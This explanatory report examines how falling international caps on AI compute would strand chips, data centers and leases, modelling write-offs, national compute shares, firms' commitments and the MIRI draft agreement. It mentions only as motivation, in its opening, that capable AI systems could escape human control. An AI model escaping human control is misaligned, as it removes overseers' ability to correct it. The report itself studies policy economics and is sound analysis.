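# Stranded compute and compensation under falling AI compute caps

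## How a falling compute cap strands chips and data centers

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It consists of specialized chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity they use. Several research groups have drafted international agreements to limit compute because they fear AI systems far more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Most of the proposed measures target hardware, because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and inspectors can count their output.

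A compute cap is an agreed limit on AI computing, and a falling cap is one that the parties lower in steps, usually every year. Either would apply to machines already bought, most of which belong to a few firms in a few states. A stranded asset is one that loses value before the end of its expected life because a rule, technology or market changed. How much a cap would strand depends most on what it limits, then on how fast it falls and how old the equipment is.

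### What a cap can limit

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by running an enormous number of calculations over a body of data until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the result, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. Inference still occupies a great deal of hardware in total, because so many customers use the models at once. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that gives 50% of its compute to research on stronger models, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, though these shares are assumed, not measured. The same chips can serve all three uses, so an owner can move them from one to another,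 and much of the argument about losses depends on this.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP it took. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an Nvidia AI accelerator that performs about 10^15 operations a second. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) treats five H100s as having roughly the same capacity as sixteen of Nvidia's older A100 chips, so an A100 is a little under a third of an H100-equivalent.

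The parties to an agreement can use these units to write three kinds of cap. They can forbid any single training run above a certain number of FLOP. They can limit the total capacity, in H100-equivalents, that a state or company may operate. Or they can limit new supply, meaning chip production and data center construction. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation* also describes a cap on the operations an actor may perform in a given period. For an owner this comes close to a limit on capacity, because working chips have to stop once the allowance is used up. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four would have an authority approve training runs in advance and two would cap chip production.

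### Why the cap would have to fall

A fixed compute cap limits AI capability less each year, because better training methods and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it.

For several years, policy papers used the same estimate, that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would take only about 1,000 in 2024. The threefold estimate is based on data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Later estimates of the yearly fall are higher.

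*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 by the research institute Epoch AI with Google DeepMind, estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The paper places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, then measures how much capability rises with compute in three families of Meta's LLaMA models. It uses these families because the models within each share one training recipe and differ mainly in size. It attributes any improvement at the frontier that extra compute can't explain to better software. The estimate ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50 because the three families give different results: LLaMA 2 implies a fourfold fall and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold one. A second calculation, which follows the most efficient models instead of the most capable, gives ninefold,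 with a range of 3 to 40.

Other recent estimates are no more precise. Anson Ho, the first author of that study, gave a personal best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* in February 2026, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and described the evidence as "pretty shoddy". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for a halt to the development of superintelligence, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match earlier models' scores fell. It puts the rate at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025 and expects about 20 for the following year, with an interval from 2 to 200. This catch-up rate is the relevant one for a cap, because a cap is meant to stop anyone from reaching a known level of capability. If a limit on run size keeps models below some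 dangerous level today, then at the sixfold rate the parties would have to cut the limit to a sixth within a year, and to a thirty-sixth within two, to keep models below that level.

Algorithmic progress might slow once a cap was in place, because some improvements help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes, which developers exploited by using ever more compute. If that is right, a limit on run size would also slow some of the progress that makes the limit less effective, and the parties could lower it more slowly. The evidence is thin, because, as Epoch AI points out, the paper's experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and its conclusion depends on extending the curves to 10^23, a hundred thousand times further. The argument also does not apply very well to gains from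 better data.

A limit on total capacity would have to follow a different rate. It addresses the amount of work that finished models can do, especially if they do AI research themselves, more than the size of any one training run, so it would have to track how fast inference becomes more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) pools four estimates into a rate of 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5 times, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5 times. Only one of the four measures inference directly, and it relies on the prices of a few open models over a short period. The other three come from training. Taken at face value, the pooled figure means that a cap meant to hold the quantity of AI work constant would have to fall each year to 40% of its previous level.

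### What each kind of cap does to owners

A limit on the size of training runs does not physically stop any chip from working. At full theoretical speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the figure in one 2025 draft agreement, in less than three hours. Building clusters of that size for training would no longer make sense, but the owner could use the same machines to serve customers. In Gan's laboratory, at most the half of the fleet that does research on stronger models would need to be reassigned.

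It is uncertain whether there would be enough inference work for the chips released from training. If inference becomes 2.5 times more efficient each year, customers have to buy 2.5 times as much AI output each year to keep the same number of chips busy, even before the chips from training are added. Those added chips would also push down the price of inference, so some of the loss would be lower income from chips that stayed in use.

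A limit on total capacity forces an owner to switch off any chips above the allowance. Those chips still work and the loans on them are still due, but they no longer earn income. The argument for such a limit is that an owner with a large fleet could leave an agreement and begin a forbidden training run almost at once, while one with fewer chips would need more time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a state that wanted to break out might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties had dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them. It would nevertheless let the chips run in monitored data centers, to keep today's AI services available.

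That choice depends on reliable monitoring. Barnett expects that states which do not trust the monitoring of chips might, as a last resort, power them off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would also end the income from inference. Koopmanschap and Barten also reserve complete shutdown for cases where verification leaves doubt. An agreement that limits only the size of training runs can therefore end up limiting capacity if inspectors cannot tell training from inference, which gives owners a financial interest in verification that works.

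A limit on new supply does not idle chips that are already running, and it may even raise their rent, because customers have fewer to choose from. The losses fall on chipmakers whose orders disappear, companies that have contracted for electricity their sites will never use, and whoever paid for half-built data centers. The investor Michael Burry estimates that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle together have more than $400 billion of construction in progress, nearly $1.2 trillion of leases that have not yet begun and more than $1.5 trillion of purchase commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Hyperscalers Are Hiding $3 Trillion In AI Liabilities*. Burry has bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, so he has a financial interest in the subject. His figures show where companies are exposed but are not a forecast of losses, because some commitments have exit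 clauses and some buildings have other uses. A data center takes three to five years to build, and its leases often run for 13 to 20 years. A company that stops building halfway has earned nothing from the site and loses everything it has spent, apart from resale value.

Hardware growth also undermines an agreement, which is the reason for limiting supply. Gan's calibration assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months while the parties pause the development of stronger models. At the start of the pause, a rival six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up in secret. Two years later, it would need only 5.74 months, although the capability gap is the same. The other side would then have about six months less to notice and respond.

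### A fleet of 100,000 chips

A simple example shows the rough size of the loss under a limit on total capacity. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, or $31,250 each. At that price, 100,000 H100-equivalents cost a company $3.125 billion, not counting the building and its power supply. The company depreciates the chips, or writes them off, by spreading their cost over the years it expects to use them. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip with an expected life of four years, for which a firm reports an expense of $10,000 a year. Spread evenly over five years, the company's expense for the 100,000 H100-equivalents is $625 million a year.

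If the cap permits the whole fleet to run in the first year, a third of it in the second, a ninth in the third, and so on, the owner still writes off all 100,000 chips, but fewer of them earn anything each year. This threefold annual cut lies between Tadepalli's factor of 2.5 for inference and the sixfold fall in training compute that Ho and colleagues estimate.

| Year | Chips the cap permits | Idle chips | Write-off on idle chips |
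|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0 | $0 |
| 2 | 33,333 | 66,667 | $417 million |
| 3 | 11,111 | 88,889 | $556 million |
| 4 | 3,704 | 96,296 | $602 million |
| 5 | 1,235 | 98,765 | $617 million |
| Total | | | $2.19 billion |

The idle chips account for $2.19 billion of write-offs, or 70% of their purchase price. If work the agreement permits brings in half their former income, the loss halves to about $1.1 billion.

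The loss depends only weakly on how fast the cap falls. A sixfold annual cut raises it from 70% to 76% of the price, and halving the cap each year still produces a 61% loss. Because there is no loss in the first year, the total cannot exceed 80%, and the first cut causes most of it. Wide disagreement about the pace of algorithmic progress therefore makes little difference to the loss on a new fleet, once the parties have decided that capacity must follow that progress.

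The age of the chips matters much more. Suppose the owner bought the same 100,000 chips in five equal yearly purchases, so that a fifth reach the end of their life each year, and buys no more. The threefold cap then idles chips with only $0.94 billion left to write off. Real fleets are younger than that, because investment in computing hardware has grown roughly 2.5-fold a year for a decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). At that rate, about 61% of a fleet, by purchase price, is less than a year old, and the loss is about $1.8 billion, not far below the loss on a brand-new fleet.

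The five-year life is an assumption, though a defensible one. Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge* reports that Amazon shortened the period over which it writes off its servers from six years to five, and that Meta uses five and a half. The machines last longer than that. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips nine years after their launch and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight, though the chips still worked in both cases. The loss in the example rises to 81% of the price with an eight-year life, and falls to 52% with the three-year life that the harshest critics of the industry's accounts propose.

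Writing off a chip in equal yearly amounts also misstates what it would have earned had it not been idled. Zeoli argues that a chip earns most of its income early in its life, which would make the later years that the cap takes away worth less than the table suggests. But rents for the older A100 and H100 have recently held steady or risen. Burry attributes this to shortages of memory and power and expects rents to drop when the shortages ease. He compares the present boom with the computer-leasing firms of the late 1960s, a case retold in Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*. Those firms wrote off their mainframes over eight years, while IBM used four. The machines kept running, as the firms had expected, but rents on them collapsed when IBM brought out a new generation, and by 1970 the firms' shares had lost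 roughly 80%. This happened without any government cap. Part of the loss on an AI chip may likewise come from the next generation of chips, and an owner who claims compensation for a cap would have to separate that part out.

### When chips wear out as fast as the cap falls

If an owner stops buying chips, an evenly aged fleet with a five-year life shrinks by a fifth of its original size each year. A cap that falls no faster than that never forces the owner to switch off a working chip. For the 100,000 chips, the cap could fall to 80,000, 60,000, 40,000 and 20,000 in successive years.

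The suppliers still lose sales. To keep its fleet at full size, the owner would have bought 20,000 chips a year, worth $625 million at the price above, but under this cap it buys none. If the cap fell by only a tenth of the original capacity each year, the owner would still buy 10,000 chips a year. Suppliers lose far more when the fleet has been growing 2.5-fold a year, because next year's purchases alone would have cost about $4.7 billion, more than the owner paid for all its current chips.

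The rule also fails for such a fleet, because less than 2% of it, by purchase price, would reach the age of five in the first year and about 4% in the second. A cap that fell by a fifth of the original capacity each year would therefore idle working chips from the start. The same cap would also idle working chips in an evenly aged fleet that lasts eight years, because only an eighth of that fleet retires each year. To apply the rule, negotiators would need to know when the owners bought their chips and when they would have scrapped them, and the scrapping dates are hard to check.

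The larger problem is that a cap falling slowly enough to strand no chips takes four years to tighten fivefold. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, algorithmic progress offsets more than that in a single year. An agreement could avoid this problem by quickly lowering the limit on the size of training runs and lowering the limit on total capacity only as chips retire. Owners would then keep their income from inference, provided that inspectors can verify what the chips are doing and that inference stays safe enough to permit.

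If capacity has to fall faster than chips retire, someone must bear the loss, and governments can decide who in several ways. Grandfathering exempts existing assets from a new rule or gives owners quotas in proportion to their past holdings. In a buyback, a government or fund buys the asset to retire it or put it to permitted use. A side payment is a transfer between parties to an agreement that makes joining worthwhile for the recipient.

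## Who holds the chips, the buildings and the debts

American companies own most of the world's AI chips and run most of them at home, so a falling cap would cost owners in the United States far more than owners anywhere else. How much more depends on how chips are assigned to countries, because a chip can be in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a customer in a third. Some estimates of national shares count chips by location and others by owner.

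### National shares of AI compute

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts compute by location. It places almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the United States as of May 2025, and less than 5% of such computing power in the European Union.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records make this estimate possible because firms in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The annual American share rose from 60% to 63% in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's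 Stunning AI Advantage*, an investor newsletter that retells the same data. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expects the country to have 80% of global computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026).

Estimates of China's share of world compute range from just under 10% to 21%, mostly because they measure different things. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but these supply less than 10% of the compute because many are weaker models. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes its 11% from Epoch AI's ownership data. That figure is measured in gigawatts of electric power, which gives extra weight to inefficient chips. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts China at 15% and the United States at 75%. *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*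 (Li, 2026) reports the 21% estimate, which comes from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who puts the United States at only 46%. His figures cover computing capacity in general and probably include ordinary servers, so they are a poor guide to a cap on AI chips.

Customs records can also miss smuggled chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The gap of about $3 billion would buy about 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices, a small part of China's total. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that the 60 or so largest sites, some of them unfinished, represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the compute deployed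 worldwide. This implies a world stock of roughly 44 million, so China would have 4.4 million if it held a tenth. Chips may also be smuggled by routes that the trade comparison can't detect.

Most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total. "Sovereign AI" projects backed by governments outside the United States accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies own most of that hardware too.

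Location and ownership differ most visibly in the Gulf. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* describes a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which will house a one-gigawatt cluster for the Emirati firm G42 and partners including OpenAI and Oracle. The campus is expected to cost more than $30 billion. That can hardly include the chips, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a site one-fiftieth the size at about $10 billion over its life. In Saudi Arabia, Humain, owned by the state's Public Investment Fund, aims for more than six gigawatts by 2034.

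American-owned chips in Abu Dhabi would count against the Emirates' allowance if an agreement counted compute by location, and against America's if it counted by owner. An American negotiator would therefore have reason to prefer counting by location, although that rule would also encourage firms to move chips to states with spare allowances. Washington's current policy, by contrast, discourages moving compute abroad. In November 2026, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers overseas.

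### Dividing a cut between two states

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, with 75 in state A, 15 in state B and the rest elsewhere. If A and B agree to a ceiling of 15 units each, A has to idle 60 units and B none. If each instead halves its capacity, A idles 37.5 units and B 7.5, and A keeps its five-to-one lead.

The equal ceiling leaves 30 units of compute running across the two states, while the halving rule leaves 45. A fair comparison would require both states to cut by two-thirds, which also leaves 30.

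| Rule | A keeps | B keeps | A idles | B idles | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Both cut by half | 37.5 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 5 to 1 |
| Both cut by two-thirds | 25 | 5 | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
| Ceilings of 20 and 10 | 20 | 10 | 55 | 5 | 2 to 1 |

A prefers the proportional cut because it idles fewer of A's chips and keeps A ahead. B prefers the equal ceiling because it ends A's lead without idling any of B's chips. B can also argue that a proportional cut makes its disadvantage permanent and requires it to give up compute for a problem that A's larger fleet did more to create. A can answer that an equal ceiling idles 80% of its fleet and none of B's.

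With 30 units left running, A idles 50 to 60 of its 75 units under every rule in the table, so the choice of rule shifts only 10 units of loss between the states. It changes the balance of computing power much more, from parity to five to one in A's favor. Payments from B to A, or from a fund to both, could settle the difference in losses fairly easily. The balance of computing power is much harder to price if either government thinks AI decides military power.

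One unit is about 440,000 H100-equivalents, so 60 idle units would be about 27 million. They would have cost about $830 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, but the owners paid less because newer chips supply more computing per dollar.

The date when the parties measure holdings also matters. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grows at the same rate for one more year, and 78% of the new chips go to A and 10% to B, A will hold 192 units and B 30, widening A's lead to 6.4 to 1. An equal ceiling at B's new level would idle 162 of A's units, up from 60 a year earlier. A government that expects a proportional rule therefore gains by waiting, but it would also lose more if the other side's rule wins.

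### The money already committed

Eight firms together plan to invest about $970 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) covers the plans of the four largest, and *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German investors' survey, covers the other four.

| Company | Planned investment, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
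| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Oracle (year to May 2027) | $92.5 billion |
| SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI | $85.6 billion |
| CoreWeave | $38 billion |
| Nebius | $27 billion |

Not all of this goes to AI, but most of the largest firms' spending goes to chips and server sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the biggest American technology companies will spend $670 billion on compute clusters this year. Chinese firms spend much less. Goldman Sachs projected that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would spend about $102 billion in 2026, against $764 billion for the five American firms, according to Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*. That ratio of 7.5 to 1 is close to the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Heffernan also gives private AI investment in 2025 as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but Chinese government funds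 make the comparison unreliable. China's current five-year plan includes a national computing network, so the Chinese state might bear more of the loss.

A firm that expects a cap can cancel plans, so planned spending overstates what a cap would strand. Signed commitments are a better measure, and the fullest disclosure comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which filed to go public in autumn 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company's November 10 filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 30, 2027, and much of the rest runs to 2045. *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026) puts the amount Anthropic expects to pay before 2031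 at $452 billion.

On these figures, payments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, then about $30 billion a year until 2045. Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was $17 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. A cap that began to tighten in the late 2020s would cut the company's revenue when its payments were highest.

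An earlier draft of the prospectus shows how much of this Anthropic could cancel. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* breaks down a smaller total, from September. Anthropic owed $161.2 billion on leases of equipment from the chip designer Broadcom. It also owed at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it used the capacity. These four commitments make up 80% of the $518 billion. Only the agreement with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, allowed Anthropic to leave at 90 days' notice.

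A government ban on using the capacity might not end Anthropic's duty to pay for it. Turner expects disputes over force majeure clauses, which excuse a party when events beyond its control prevent performance, and over clauses on changes in the law. If such a clause released Anthropic, the loss would pass to Google or Amazon, which would have chips but no customer for them. If it didn't, Anthropic would have to pay for idle machines until it ran out of money, and the remaining loss would then fall on its suppliers. Anthropic's commitments to the cloud firms and those firms' own investment partly pay for the same chips, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

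A limit only on the size of training runs might still hurt Anthropic more than the laboratory modelled in the first section, which gave half its compute to research on stronger models. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and at least 66% on training, research and internal use, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Not all of that research needs large runs, so the limit could displace well under 66% of Anthropic's compute spending.

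OpenAI's plans are larger and less firm. In *The State of the AI Market in Wartime*, Heffernan (2026) counts 26 gigawatts of announced capacity: 10 with Nvidia, 6 with the chipmaker AMD and 10 with Broadcom, using OpenAI's own chips. At the value that Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a 100-megawatt site, 26 gigawatts would be worth about $2.6 trillion over its life. However, the Nvidia deal began as a letter of intent, which normally leaves both sides free to withdraw, and a cap announced early enough would prevent most of the planned spending.

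The large firms used to pay for data centers out of profits, but now they borrow. In the third quarter of 2026, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier (Finance.ua, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*). The five largest American firms issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion in 2027 (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026).

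CoreWeave and Nebius are specialist cloud firms, which rent out AI chips and have few other businesses. Lenders to such firms often take the chips as security, and Turner lists falling chip values among the threats to this kind of borrowing. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, a similar firm, each fell more than 30% in October 2026 as investors worried about debt and the cost of expansion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. A cap could push such a firm into default well before it caused Microsoft financial trouble.

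### How long a chip keeps its value

The loss on the 100,000-chip fleet depended on how long the chips were assumed to last. The large firms assume five to six years in their accounts, while their harshest critics assume three.

The accounting life matters even more if a government pays owners the book value of their chips, meaning the cost not yet written off. If a cap idles a $40,000 chip two years after purchase, an owner who writes chips off over six years still has $26,667 on the books, one who uses five years has $24,000 and one who uses three has $13,333. The first owner would receive twice as much as the last for the same chip, and firms would want to lengthen their accounting lives as soon as they expected such a scheme.

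Critics who favor a short useful life for chips point to how quickly new hardware improves. A chip stops being worth running when its rent no longer covers its electricity and upkeep, even if it still works. Suppose a new chip does eight times the work of an old one and rents for $8 an hour. Customers will pay about $1 an hour for the old chip, and if electricity and upkeep cost 50 cents, the owner keeps 50 cents. If the next generation does 2.2 times as much work again at the same rent, the old chip will rent for about 45 cents an hour, which is less than it costs to run, and the owner will switch it off.

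The rents in that example are invented, but the multiples are Epoch AI's estimates, as reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200 for running AI agents, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, to have 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300. These multiples are calculated, and when Epoch AI checked them against a real model, the GB300 produced about half the predicted output.

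Defenders of longer useful lives can answer that old chips lose income to new ones only when buyers can get enough of the new ones, and in 2026 they could not. Anthropic says customer demand exceeds the compute available to it. Recent rents on older chips support the companies' estimate of five or six years over the critics' three, but only while the shortage lasts.

A cap on total capacity would prolong the shortage and raise the price of the remaining legal compute, and owners would earn a scarcity rent on the chips they kept. They would idle their oldest and least efficient chips, so the loss would be smaller than the number of idle chips multiplied by the average cost of a chip.

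Owners of new hardware would do best under a cap measured in peak operations. Epoch AI estimates that between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total peak speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold and their capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster largely because newer chips have more and faster memory. A GB300 would therefore do more work per permitted unit than an H200. Such a cap would favor the United States, since China depends more on weaker chips.

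A public market price would help settle such claims. Turner mentions proposals for futures contracts on GPU computing time. Futures prices from before anyone expected a cap could show what an idled chip would otherwise have earned.

### Who would finally bear the loss

Shareholders of the five largest owners would lose first, and doubts about AI spending have already cost them money without any cap. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion of market value in one day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Pension funds and ordinary savers hold these companies through index funds, so much of the loss would reach people who never chose to invest in AI.

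Anthropic's owners are more varied. The investors in its May funding round included the fund manager T. Rowe Price, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix (Anthropic, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that one investment fund had about 18% of its assets in the company.

Lenders to Microsoft or Google are well protected because those firms earn large profits elsewhere, while lenders who finance chips for a single customer depend on guarantees. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom covers the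 difference.

For every $100 outstanding, if the equipment sells for $40, Broadcom would pay $32.50 and the lenders would lose $27.50. If a cap made the equipment unsellable, Broadcom would pay $72.50, and the lenders would still lose $27.50. Broadcom's liability could reach about $43 billion. The guarantee works well when one customer fails and others want the chips, but a cap would cut the resale value of all such chips at once. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA also considers chips of this design harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School says supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

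A scheme that compensates owners would pay chipmakers nothing for their lost orders. Nvidia's data center revenue in its latest quarter was $107.6 billion, of which $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud firms, according to *Nvidia kassiert 60 Milliarden Dollar von den Hyperscalern* (2026). Most of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan at TSMC, whose factories and packaging lines handle nearly every leading AI chip. In South Korea, Samsung and SK hynix would lose both memory orders and part of their investment in Anthropic. Taiwan and South Korea each have far less AI compute than the United States, so a cap negotiated only between the largest holders could seriously harm them without giving them a say.

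Utilities build lines and substations for a data center expecting to sell it power for decades. If the site shuts down, their other customers may have to cover the remaining cost unless the developer has paid in advance. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity in the United States, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting such large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centers need but is still working out what to do about sites it leases, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

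State and local governments have also paid in advance, through tax breaks. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, typical state incentives are worth $338 million to the owner of a 100-megawatt site. Many incentives exempt server purchases from sales tax, and a state cannot collect that tax later if the servers stop running after a year. The state would also lose any other taxes the site had been paying.

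Foreign owners might be able to use claims under investment treaties to pass part of their loss to taxpayers in the state that idled their chips. Turner cites a Dutch chipmaker's Chinese owner, which is seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands after the government intervened in the chipmaker on national security grounds.

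## What two proposed AI agreements would do to chip owners

Two detailed proposals would severely restrict AI computing without taking anyone's chips. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 would ban most of the training and research that frontier laboratories now do, but owners would keep their hardware and could still serve customers with existing models. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends Plan A, under which the world's computing capacity would keep growing below a ceiling while the United States and China monitored nearly all of it. Owners would lose money under both proposals, though neither centers on a capacity limit that falls by a fixed step each year.

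### Training and research under the MIRI draft

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the MIRI agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

Article IV would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and the technical body would see the code and training data. Companies could train their older models further, but only up to 10^23 FLOP, which 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach in about 17 minutes at full theoretical speed. The technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the 10^24 limit.

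Owners of existing models would gain something from this. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and these could stay in service. Since nobody could legally train a more powerful successor, each would probably earn money for longer than it would today.

Article VIII would ban or control research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, research on spreading training across unmonitored sites, and work on better AI chips. Companies therefore could not move chips from large training runs to experiments with new training methods, which a limit on run size alone would allow. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents used 66% of them, the estimated minimum share at Anthropic, for training, research and internal use. If it found no customers for those chips, it would write off about $2.06 billion on idle machines over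 five years, nearly as much as under a capacity cap that fell threefold each year. The real loss would be smaller, because some of the internal use is running finished models, which would stay legal, and the company would find customers for some of the chips.

On the other hand, the same research ban would keep better AI chips from replacing old ones, so an H100 could earn money until it wore out. The ban would also slow research on making inference more efficient, so customers would need more chips for the same service than they otherwise would.

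Scher and colleagues want the research ban mainly so that the parties would not have to keep lowering their limits. Without it, algorithmic progress would force inspectors to watch ever smaller clusters, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. If some research continued in secret, the technical body could still lower the limits, and its director could do so immediately where delay posed a security risk. The director's change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. With a cap that had published yearly steps, owners would at least know how many chips to buy, but these limits might not change for a decade or might drop overnight.

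### Where the chips may be and what they may do

Article V would apply to any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Within 120 days, each state would have to find these clusters on its territory, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of their location and type, with serial numbers where available. Most data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, in private hands, once they had monitoring and security equipment. Owners of fewer than 1,000 would have to send their chips to a larger monitored site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. Scher and colleagues do not say who would pay for the equipment or the moves.

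The appendix gives a slower timetable than the article does. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. They would take two years to reach the rest. The monitored sites might also need new buildings before they could take in everyone else's chips. A university with 64 H100s could therefore miss the legal deadline through no fault of its own.

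Selling chips would become slower, because an owner would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any and the technical body would have to approve the transfer. It would normally allow sales between member states and refuse sales to anyone outside. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, and the owner could not sell the parts without permission. Lenders who hold chips as security would have fewer buyers and a longer wait after a default. Only member states could host chip clusters, so if the United Arab Emirates stayed out, owners of chips in Abu Dhabi, including American companies, would have to move them or lose the use of them.

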